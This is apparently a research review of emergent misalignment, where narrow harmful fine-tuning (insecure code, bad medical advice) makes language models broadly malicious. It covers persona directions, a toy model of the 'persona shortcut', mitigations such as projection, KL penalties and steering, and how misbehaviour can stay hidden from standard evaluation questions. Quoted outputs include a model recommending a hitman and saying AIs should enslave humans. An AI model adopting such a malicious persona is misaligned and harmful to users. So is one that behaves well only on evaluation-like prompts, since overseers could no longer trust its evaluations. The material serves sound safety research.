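# Preventing emergent misalignment by removing the persona shortcut: which mitigations work, which fail, and why

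## Emergent misalignment, the persona behind it, and how both are measured

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a particular task. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes suggested a hitman to a user who had complained about their husband. Researchers first reported the effect in February 2025 and have since produced it with bad medical advice, bad car-maintenance advice and even lists of numbers, in models from several companies.

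A leading explanation is that the model already represents malicious characters, learned from the many in its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them because this is an easy way to fit the data. If that is right, a developer might prevent the broad misalignment by blocking this change during training, penalizing it, or making it unnecessary.

### The insecure-code experiment

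In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the original experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained only code, with a vulnerability that the reply didn't mention. One training example asks for a function that copies a file. The code in the reply copies the file, then gives every user of the machine full permissions on the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on requests it had not seen. It had learned the narrow task, meaning the behaviour shown in the training data.

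The group then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored user might try. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples, and the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model suggested that the bored user look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet, and it declared that AIs should enslave humans. The eight questions were a selection, and the rate was 6% over a wider set of 48, so the 20% figure applies to prompts that are good at eliciting the behaviour.

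*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicates the GPT-4o result, finding the insecure-code model worse on all six benchmarks tried, with the largest change on deception (23 percentage points). Misalignment rates vary a great deal between models. Betley and colleagues found about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, almost nothing with the small GPT-4o-mini, and 4.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. The low rate on Qwen makes mitigations harder to study, because most of them need access to the weights, and a starting rate of a few per cent leaves little room to see an improvement.

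Two controls tested how much the insecure code contributed to the misbehaviour. One trained the model on the same requests, but with secure code as the replies. The other kept the insecure replies, but the user asked for insecure code openly and gave a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither control produced comparable misbehaviour on the standard questions, although *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) later found some in GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled the educational training data.

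The educational control is the more informative of the two because the model was trained on exactly the same completions, so the vulnerable code cannot by itself be the cause. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the data causes the effect. Malice would explain why someone hid a flaw in a stranger's program, but it isn't needed to explain why someone gave the same code to a teacher who asked for a flawed example.

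Later work added datasets in which the harm is easier to see. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) call a dataset covert if nothing in the text signals harm, as with insecure code, and overt if the harm is visible, as with bad medical advice. Text datasets tend to produce much higher rates of emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 4.0% after training on insecure code and 19.8% after training on bad medical advice, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with no mitigation.

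### Fine-tuning, LoRA and rank

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). What it assigns depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so as to reduce the loss, which for a prompt $x$ and a training answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

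The loss falls as the training answers become more probable, and it doesn't measure what the model does on any other prompt. Many different settings of the weights could fit 6,000 coding examples about equally well but make the model behave quite differently when someone asks about a marriage, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training produces.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper method that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds on top:

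$$W' = W + s\,BA.$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts 320,000. LoRA also needs less hardware. Drake and Eberstadt needed eight H100 processors to fully fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, but only one smaller processor for LoRA.

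The rank also limits the kind of change possible, because the added part can shift its matrix's output only within the same $r$ independent directions for every input. At rank 1, it can shift the output only along a single line, by an amount that depends on the input. Even this can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, so the effect does not require a complex change to the network. Most experiments on open models use rank 32.

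### Scoring answers, and the trouble with denominators

Almost everyone scores the answers with a second language model, the judge. Betley and colleagues use GPT-4o and print its instructions in the supplement to their article. It reads each question and answer and rates the answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. A coherence of 50 means the answer more or less makes sense but rambles, and a false or nasty answer can still score 100 for coherence. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. The judge can also reply that the answer is a refusal or only code, which is common with models trained on code.

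The broad misalignment rate is the share of answers to unrelated questions that are misaligned yet coherent, but papers use different denominators. Betley and colleagues divide by the number of coherent answers, while Drake and Eberstadt divide by the number of all answers. When Drake and Eberstadt reproduced the Qwen2.5-Coder result, the same model scored 6.6% by the first method and 4.8% by the second.

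For a mitigation the difference can be much larger. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers before and after some intervention, with these invented results:

| | Coherent answers | Misaligned and coherent | Share of coherent answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 90 | 10% | 9% |
| After | 400 | 40 | 10% | 4% |

The intervention has damaged the model's ability to answer, and the answers that still make sense are as misaligned as before. Misalignment seems to fall by more than half over all answers because that measure includes the answers that no longer make sense.

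*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment that pushes a model's internal state towards misalignment with increasing strength. The misalignment rate rises with the strength of the push while the text stays fluent. At the next strength, the text becomes incoherent and the rate drops, which would look like a recovery on a chart of that rate alone.

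Dividing by only the coherent answers can leave too small a sample to estimate the misalignment rate precisely. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's tests, a model trained on code produced only 38 coherent answers in prose. None was misaligned, but the true rate could still be several per cent.

The choice of divisor also affects comparisons between datasets. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested models trained on odd but harmless preferences, drawing 150 answers to each of the eight questions, or 1,200 per dataset. After training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, 918 answers were coherent and 54 of those were misaligned, which is 5.9% of coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers. After training on scatological tastes, 1,039 answers were coherent and 47 of those were misaligned, or 4.5% and 3.9%. The gap between the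 two datasets is 1.4 percentage points when measured over coherent answers and 0.6 when measured over all answers.

Judges, questions and cut-offs differ as well. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, use a stricter definition that counts only malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) raises the coherence cut-off from 50 to 70. The main conventions are these:

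| Study | Questions | Judge | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | 8 | GPT-4o | Excluded |
| Wang and colleagues | 44 | GPT-4o, stricter rubric | Replaced by a new sample |
| Kaczér and colleagues | 24 (8 in three formats) | GPT-4o-mini | Reported as a separate rate |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 8 | Qwen3-Next-80B | Kept in the denominator |

A rate from one row is therefore a poor basis for judging a rate from another. Comparing treated and untreated models within one study, under the same judge, is much safer, provided the study also reports the share of coherent answers.

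There is a deeper objection to the single rate, which is that it hides what kind of misbehaviour has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark study, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, among them deception, sycophancy, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. They used 3,202 test items and left out those that fell within the training domain. For each behaviour they compared the rate $r$ before fine-tuning with the rate $r'$ after it, as a fraction of the room left for things to get worse:

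$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the usual eight-question rate tracked the average size of the shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was poor at showing which behaviours had shifted. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, and most of the largest gaps were in deception. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination scores shifted by an average of 0.18.

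Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance. Still, the mismatch is several times larger than the noise they measured by resampling the test items. A mitigation that brings the eight-question rate to zero has stopped the model from giving blatantly evil answers to those eight questions. Few mitigation studies separately measure whether it has also stopped the model from deceiving people.

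### Finding the persona inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some directions in that space are associated with recognisable properties of the text, and a persona direction is one that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Researchers can measure how far a model's activations lie along this direction, or steer the model by adding a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs.

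The idea that such a direction lies behind emergent misalignment comes from Wang and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set (here 2.1 million). They trained it on text from GPT-4o's original training so that its features would reflect what the model knew before any fine-tuning. They then compared GPT-4o with versions fine-tuned on wrong advice and listed the thousand features whose activity had risen most. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment.

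One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", stood out. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and to role-play jailbreaks in chat logs. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

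The steering result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the group selected the features for their power to steer. Other evidence does not have this problem. The same feature became more active after training on quite different subjects, and its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers through reinforcement learning (training on a reward instead of example answers) sometimes wrote in their working notes that they had a "bad boy persona".

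Two simpler methods need no autoencoder. Drake and Eberstadt take a model that already misbehaves, average its activations over misaligned answers and over aligned answers, and subtract one mean from the other to get a direction. This direction is based on the model's actual behaviour, but the method requires enough misaligned answers to average, and one of their training runs produced too few.

Kaczér and colleagues use a recipe from earlier work on persona vectors that avoids this requirement. They put the same questions to an ordinary model under two system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation), one telling it to be evil and the other to be helpful. They keep the questions on which both prompts worked, and at each layer $l$ compute

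$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{l,i}^{\text{evil}} - a_{l,i}^{\text{helpful}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions kept, and $a_{l,i}^{\text{evil}}$ and $a_{l,i}^{\text{helpful}}$ are the mean activations over the evil and the helpful answer to question $i$. A developer can do this before any fine-tuning has taken place, which makes it practical for prevention. The risk is that the evil character a prompt calls up may not be quite the one that a given dataset would.

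Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of directions from four datasets suggests that this risk is real. They measured the cosine of the angle between directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), after correcting for activations varying much more along some directions than others. Directions from repeated runs on insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. Between different datasets, the highest cosine was 0.27, for insecure code and bad medical advice, and the rest were between 0.03 and 0.12. They conclude that the persona is a subspace, meaning several partly related directions taken together, so a method that blocks only one direction may leave the rest open.

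Their causal tests support this. In a model trained on bad medical advice, they used projection, which removes the component of the activations along a direction each time the model runs. Removing the model's own persona direction cut the misalignment rate from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. The direction therefore accounts for much of the misalignment, though about half remained in this test. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same medical model did not eliminate the misalignment.

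### The persona shortcut

Wang and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why training strengthens the persona. Under their explanation, a malicious character makes insecure code or bad advice more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the training loss without the model having to learn the narrow task in isolation. The model also takes on the character's other habits, so it misbehaves broadly. This is the persona shortcut, and because it is a claim about the training loss, researchers can also test it by measuring that loss.

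A rival explanation is that fine-tuning simply wears away the model's safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* leans towards this view because the models that start out best aligned lose the most alignment. Several results suggest that erosion is not the full explanation. Wang and colleagues got similar misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues got it from a base model, which has no training as an assistant. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning moved their assistant models back towards the base model by about the same amount whether the code was secure or insecure. It moved them towards the persona only when the code was insecure and the fine-tuning used LoRA. Erosion evidently happens, but in these models it does not distinguish the runs that become misaligned from those that do not.

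In 2026, Soligo and colleagues compared general misalignment with misalignment in a single domain to explain why training favours the general solution. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the finding, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues could suppress it with a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities, but the misalignment returned after a little training without the penalty. Drake and Eberstadt say the same work presents general misalignment as the lower-loss solution. The two descriptions are consistent if a given amount of change to the weights reduces the loss more when it produces general misalignment than when it produces the narrow kind.

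This is good support for the idea of a shortcut. But according to Drake and Eberstadt, that work compared LoRA with full fine-tuning only on a 14-billion-parameter model and overt text datasets, so the comparison does not settle what happens with covert code in larger models. The broad solution could also be efficient without being a character, so the case for a persona in particular rests on the steering and projection experiments.

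## Theory: how each kind of constraint should change the cheapest solution

If the persona shortcut exists, each kind of mitigation should affect it differently. A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows how. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Two routes to the same output

Let $p$ be the strength of the persona and $q$ the strength of a skill dedicated to the narrow task. On the training prompts the output is

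$$f = 3p + q,$$

and the training data call for $f = 1$. Both numbers start at 0. The coefficient 3 represents the shortcut, since it makes a change in the persona improve the fit more than an equal change in the dedicated skill. On unrelated prompts only $p$ has any effect, so $p$ also measures broad misalignment.

Many pairs of values fit the data exactly, including $p = 0$ with $q = 1$, which would cause no broad misalignment. But gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each parameter in proportion to how much changing it reduces the loss. Here $p$ always moves three times as far as $q$, so training ends at $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, with the persona supplying 90% of the output.

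This is also the smallest change that fits the data, measured by $p^2 + q^2$, which is 0.1 here and 1 for the dedicated skill alone. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves more generally that when many solutions of a linear model fit the data, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the one nearest its starting point.

Language models are not linear, so the theorem is only a guide to their behavior. Developers also tend to train them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's steps. In the toy example, Adam would move $p$ and $q$ by equal amounts and stop at 0.25 each. The persona's share would fall to 75%, so it would still dominate, but the size of its lead depends on the optimizer.

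### Forbidding the persona, or making room for the skill

Projection deletes the $3p$ term from the output during training. Changing $p$ then has no effect on the loss, so $p$ stays at 0 and $q$ rises to 1, which completes the fit. When the developer removes the projection, $p$ is still 0. This solution requires a change ten times as large by the measure above. If real networks behave like this, persona-orthogonal fine-tuning should prevent broad misalignment and leave the narrow task intact.

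Capacity works more gradually. Suppose that there are $n$ dedicated parameters instead of one, each with a coefficient of 1. The smallest change that fits now gives the persona a share of

$$\frac{9}{9+n},$$

which is 90% for $n = 1$, 50% for $n = 9$ and 10% for $n = 81$. The value of $p$ itself falls from 0.3 to about 0.17 and then 0.03. The rank of a LoRA fine-tune is a loose counterpart of $n$, since a higher rank leaves more room for a dedicated skill.

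Drake and Eberstadt propose a similar account, in which the outcome depends on both capacity and the task's distance from broad misalignment. Covert insecure code is a distant task, so a low-rank fine-tune lacks the capacity to learn it separately and strengthens the persona instead, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity. Bad medical advice is closer, and learning it leads to broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning. In the toy model, a closer task has a larger coefficient on $p$. With a coefficient of 9 instead of 3, the persona supplies 90% of the output even with nine dedicated parameters.

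The weak part of this account is the distance, because without an independent measurement of it, almost any pattern of results could fit some choice of distances. Drake and Eberstadt arrived at distance by ruling out other explanations, such as how explicit the harm is, and their direct geometric measure of it separated the datasets poorly. They also use distance to explain why full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns GPT-4o but not their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They hypothesize that code lies closer to misalignment in GPT-4o, but they can't measure the distance in that model.

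### Penalizing changes to the weights

An L2-SP penalty adds the squared size of the change to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - 3p - q)^2 + \lambda\,(p^2 + q^2).$$

With $\lambda = 10$, training ends at $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.05$. Broad misalignment has halved, but the output on the training prompts has also fallen to 0.5. The persona still supplies 90% of that output, because the ratio of $p$ to $q$ is 3 to 1 at every penalty strength. A developer could get the same result by stopping training halfway.

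The penalty was originally meant to preserve what a network had learned from an earlier task. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommends it for this purpose in image networks, and finds it much more effective than the usual penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. Staying near the old weights limits how much the network forgets. But it doesn't favour one small change over another, and we assume that the persona is the small change.

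Real networks may do worse than the toy suggests. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) studied a model that picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. A "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal. With 25,800 lists, the student did so 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time after LoRA at rank 1, which agrees with the toy's prediction about capacity.

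Feng and colleagues' results with penalties do not match the toy model, in which a penalty can only shrink $p$. With 10,000 lists, a student trained at rank 256 barely acquired the preference, but adding an L2 penalty raised the preference to about the level of an unpenalized student at rank 8, or higher. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that the hidden preference is a simple change. They also argue that a solution that memorizes its examples has to grow with each new one, while a solution that captures their common source does not. The toy model can't represent that difference because it has only one training example.

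If a malicious persona is a simple change in the same sense, a penalty on the weights could increase its share. This is far from established, because the traits in these experiments were mostly harmless preferences and the group tuned the learning rates and penalties to find the strongest transfer.

### Penalizing changes to behaviour, and adding data

A developer can also penalize changes in what the model outputs. The KL penalty in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues has the form

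$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities of the trained model $\theta$ depart from those of the original model $\theta_0$. They compute it on the training prompts, which are the prompts where the developer wants the model to change.

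The equivalent in the toy model is a penalty on $f^2$. Weighted equally with the fit, it lowers the output to 0.5, and the smallest change that gives this output is again $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.05$. The penalty depends only on the output, not on which route produced it.

Computing the penalty on unrelated prompts changes the result completely. The output there is $3p$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - 3p - q)^2 + \lambda\,(3p)^2.$$

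For any positive $\lambda$, this is zero only at $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so the model learns the whole task through the dedicated skill. A weaker penalty makes the model reach this solution more slowly but doesn't change it. The choice of prompts for a KL penalty should therefore matter more than the penalty's strength.

Adding good answers to unrelated questions should have much the same effect, since each one adds the requirement that $3p = 0$. Kaczér and colleagues give this reasoning for mixing such data into a fine-tune, and conclude that a developer should add examples that the persona answers badly. An example that the persona would answer just as well doesn't push $p$ toward zero. The added data should therefore work best when the answers are improbable under a misaligned model but not under an aligned one.

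### Supplying the persona from outside

Preventative steering adds a fixed amount $s$ of the persona during training, so the output becomes $3(p + s) + q$. With $s = 0.2$, steering supplies 0.6 of the output and training supplies the remaining 0.4, ending at $p = 0.12$ and $q = 0.04$. Broad misalignment is 60% lower than with ordinary training, but the model under-learns the task, because its output on the training prompts is only 0.4 once steering stops. With $s = 1/3$, steering supplies the whole output, so training changes nothing. With larger $s$, $p$ becomes negative, and the persona ends up weaker than before training.

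Steering away from the persona has the opposite effect. With $s = -0.2$, the output starts at $-0.6$, so training has to add 1.6. Training ends at $p = 0.48$ and $q = 0.16$, which makes broad misalignment 60% higher than with no intervention. Drake and Eberstadt saw misalignment roughly double when they steered away from the persona while training on bad medical advice. Unlike projecting the persona out, subtracting it still allows training to lower the loss by increasing $p$.

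An inoculation prompt supplies the persona in words. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a formula for its effect:

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^{*} - T_s).$$

Here $T^{*}$ is the level of some trait in the training answers, $T_s$ is the level that the prompt already elicits before training, and $\Delta T$ is how much training increases the trait when the model runs without the prompt. The factor $k$ describes how well learning carries over from one prompt to the other. In the toy example, $k = 1$, $T^{*} = 1$ and $T_s = 0.6$. By this formula, a good inoculation prompt elicits the bad trait as strongly as it appears in the training data and elicits the wanted trait as little as possible.

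Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-4.1 mini with harmless traits. When the training answers were both playful and brief, training with a prompt that asked for brevity taught the model most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, a prompt asking for playfulness also stopped the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm as well. Narrow harmful tasks could easily have the same problem. A prompt that calls for malice will probably elicit some bad medical advice too, and training then puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

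Steering fits the toy model better than prompting does. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found that steering a model more strongly towards an "evil" persona weakened and then reversed the training pressure along that direction. As in the toy model, the loss was lowest near the steering strength at which the pressure changed sign. Inoculation prompts moved this pressure close to zero, but they worked just as well when the researchers removed the pressure from training. A prompt must therefore do something besides set the value of $s$.

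### Predictions for each family

The toy gives the following predictions for five families of mitigation, with the penalties split by where they apply:

| Family | Example | Persona after training | Narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Persona-orthogonal fine-tuning | Unchanged from the start | Learned in full, through a larger change |
| Penalize, on the weights or training prompts | L2-SP penalty, usual KL penalty | Weaker, but only as far as the fit is worse | Under-learned |
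| Penalize, on unrelated prompts | KL penalty on general questions | Unchanged from the start | Learned in full |
| Supply from outside | Preventative steering, inoculation prompting | Weaker, and below its starting level if oversupplied | Under-learned once the support stops |
| Add capacity | Higher LoRA rank, full fine-tuning | Weaker, with less benefit for tasks that suit the persona | Learned in full |
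| Add data | Good answers to unrelated questions | Unchanged from the start, if the persona would answer them badly | Learned in full |

We expect less broad misalignment in every row, so a fall in that rate alone can't show which mechanism caused it. Performance on the narrow task is more informative because it separates mitigations that redirect learning from those that reduce it.

### Where real networks can depart from the toy

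The toy model has a single persona direction, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found several. Suppose the toy model had a second harmful route $r$, so that $f = 3p + 2r + q$. Projecting out $p$ then gives $r = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, so the remaining harmful route supplies 80% of the output.

The second route could be any feature that helps with the task and also affects other prompts, not necessarily a persona. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives some reason to expect such routes. It reports on full fine-tuning of models that had a steering direction built into their weights. Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the built-in edit, even when the original behaviour had largely returned, apparently by another route.

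The toy model also assumes that a dedicated skill exists and that a single number controls the persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* casts doubt on both assumptions. In its experiments, projecting the persona out of the activations during training eliminated broad misalignment, but it also eliminated the narrow behaviour, which should survive according to the toy model. One possible reason is that giving reckless advice in a single field is already part of the persona. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had almost no effect on misalignment. In the toy model, freezing $p$ and deleting $3p$ give identical results, but in a network many weights can influence the activations along one direction.

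The toy model also can't represent behavior that depends on context, because $p$ has the same value on every prompt. A real model could learn to show the persona only when a prompt resembles its training data, and would then look safe on the standard eight questions. Inoculation risks this because the training prompt itself could become the trigger. Tan and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggest that their inoculated models may have learned the trait conditionally.

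Finally, adding capacity in the toy model brings $p$ towards zero but never below it. Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning moved their 32-billion-parameter model slightly against the persona direction, whether they trained it on secure or insecure code. No value of $n$ produces that, so full fine-tuning can't simply be LoRA with a very high rank.

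## Measurements of the persona in the loss, the gradients and the weights

In the toy model, the persona is a shortcut because raising $p$ lowers the training loss faster than raising $q$ does. A real network has a persona direction instead of a parameter $p$, and researchers can shift the activations along it and measure how the loss changes. Drake and Eberstadt did this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and also looked for the direction in the final weights. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports related measurements on the 14-billion-parameter version. Both papers conclude that harmful fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already had. Much of their evidence fits this conclusion, but several of the measurements don't fit easily with the idea that the persona is a shortcut.

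### The slope of the training loss

The probe runs the model on a training answer, adds a small multiple $\alpha$ of the persona direction $v$ to the activations $h$, and measures how fast the loss changes:

$$g = \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}(h + \alpha v)\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

A negative $g$ means that adding a little of the persona makes the training answers more probable. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt measured a slope $g$ of -0.52 for the model before any fine-tuning, and about 0 for a random direction of the same length. Adding the persona therefore lowers the loss at the start of fine-tuning, as the shortcut explanation requires.

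However, the slope on secure code was -0.37, about 70% as steep as on insecure code, and there is no obvious reason a malicious persona would help the model predict secure code. Most of the slope probably comes from something the two datasets share, perhaps just the format of replying with only code. Only the remaining 0.15 is specific to the insecure examples. LoRA training on secure code also barely moved the model along the persona direction, so a negative slope is not enough to make training move the model in that direction.

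After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was about -0.004, and steering in either direction changed the loss by at most 0.01. Drake and Eberstadt infer that the model had built a dedicated skill and no longer had any use for the persona. The slope alone can't establish this, because training flattens the loss along every direction it can reach. In the toy model, the slope along $p$ ends at zero even though the persona supplies 90% of the output. The comparison with three other datasets is more informative, because there the slope stayed much larger after the same kind of training:

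| Training data | Size of slope after full fine-tuning | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate. Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to misalignment would match by chance one time in 24. Each result comes from a single training seed, and Drake and Eberstadt call the screen tentative. In this form it has little practical use, because it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned, and a developer who has that model can ask it the eight questions instead.

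Drake and Eberstadt's 7-billion-parameter model had a starting slope close to zero (+0.024) on insecure code, which agrees with how little misalignment that data produced at this size. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of its answers misaligned, and the slope at the end was only 0.013. The 32-billion-parameter model had a similar misalignment rate with a slope of 0.150. Drake and Eberstadt warn that slopes from models of different sizes are not on a common scale, and suggest that the smaller model became misaligned by a direct route that needs no shortcut. They may be right, but then a small slope would not guarantee a low misalignment rate.

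In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a fine-tuned model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with LoRA, using several learning-rate schedules. Some of these repeatedly raised the rate, which can move the weights from one solution to another. No run matched or beat another's training loss while being meaningfully better aligned, and the apparent exceptions shrank as they added evaluation questions. Across their other models and datasets, lower training loss usually went with more misalignment.

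We would expect this if the broad solution is hard to avoid. It is weak evidence for a persona in particular, because any account in which learning the data causes the misalignment predicts the same result. A schedule also changes only how fast the weights move at each stage, so the search left out most ways of steering training to a different solution.

### Where the weight change goes

If LoRA takes the shortcut, its weight changes should push the activations along the persona direction more than chance would. Drake and Eberstadt measured how strongly each change projects onto that direction and divided the result by a random baseline of matched size. A value of 1 means no more than chance. Pooled over four training runs, the values were:

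| Fine-tune | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, assistant model | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| LoRA, base model | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Full fine-tuning, assistant model | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Full fine-tuning, base model | 1.32 | 1.28 |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out. This comparison is better evidence than the loss slopes because it uses matched datasets and repeated runs. The test somewhat favours this result, because the persona direction came from models that were also trained on insecure code with LoRA. Another model trained that way would probably resemble them in whatever it learned from the insecure dataset, malicious or not. The secure-code control removes the effect of learning to write code, but not every other difference between the datasets.

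Drake and Eberstadt report that the same kind of measurement was inconclusive for bad medical advice, because the weight change scored 2.40 on the persona direction and 2.00 on a direction for sentiment, which is unrelated to misalignment. They rely instead on the activations, which moved much further along the persona direction than along an unrelated one.

### Erosion versus amplification

The weight measurements do not rule out the possibility that fine-tuning erodes safety training rather than amplifying a persona. To distinguish these explanations, Drake and Eberstadt defined an alignment direction as the difference between the activations of the assistant model and those of the base model it came from. Erosion is movement backwards along this direction, while amplification is movement forwards along the persona direction. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of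 about 0.04, so movement along one hardly changes the position along the other.

All the assistant models showed large erosion, with cosines between -0.75 and -0.80. Only LoRA on insecure code produced movement towards the persona, with a cosine of +0.11. The fully fine-tuned models eroded as much as the others but gave almost no misaligned answers, so erosion is not enough to cause emergent misalignment in these models.

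Erosion doesn't seem to be necessary either. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the base model on insecure code with LoRA, it moved slightly towards the assistant model (a cosine of +0.24), which is the opposite of erosion. It still gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more than the secure-code control.

However, the persona accounts for only a small part of the total movement. The squared cosine between the movement and a direction gives the share of the squared movement that lies along that direction. For the assistant model trained on insecure code with LoRA, that share is about 56% for erosion and just over 1% for the persona. More than 40% lies along directions that neither measure covers, and movement along those directions could also contribute to the misbehaviour.

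Zhang and colleagues also tested erosion by comparing which questions the pre-trained and fine-tuned models did badly on. If fine-tuning merely uncovered the pre-trained model, these should be the same questions. The average correlation between the models' harmlessness scores was 0.30 on both of the larger question sets, so the pre-trained scores explained about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned scores. Even this correlation may not reflect erosion, since some questions probably lead to bad answers from any model.

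### Transplanting the direction

A direction can grow during training without causing misaligned answers. To test whether the persona direction causes them, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one misaligned model and added it to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining. Across three training runs, the recipients gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they received a random direction of the same size.

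A larger test used 2,000 answers per condition. The base model gave 71 misaligned answers with the persona direction added, 18 with a random direction and 11 with nothing added. A model trained on secure code gave 67, 1 and 3 in the same conditions. The misaligned answers covered all eight questions, and the difference from the controls was larger when Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent answers. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

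Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth training run because only one of the model's 251 coherent prose answers was misaligned, too few to compute a direction. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the 2.83% figure covers only runs in which misalignment had already appeared. In a separate test, two instruction-tuned models gave almost no misaligned answers when given the direction, so having a persona direction doesn't mean a model will readily act on it.

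### A persona found before any harmful training

The shortcut needs a persona that exists before the harmful fine-tune. Drake and Eberstadt tested a classifier that used the persona direction in the base model. Given one misaligned answer and one aligned answer, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. But the direction came from a misaligned model.

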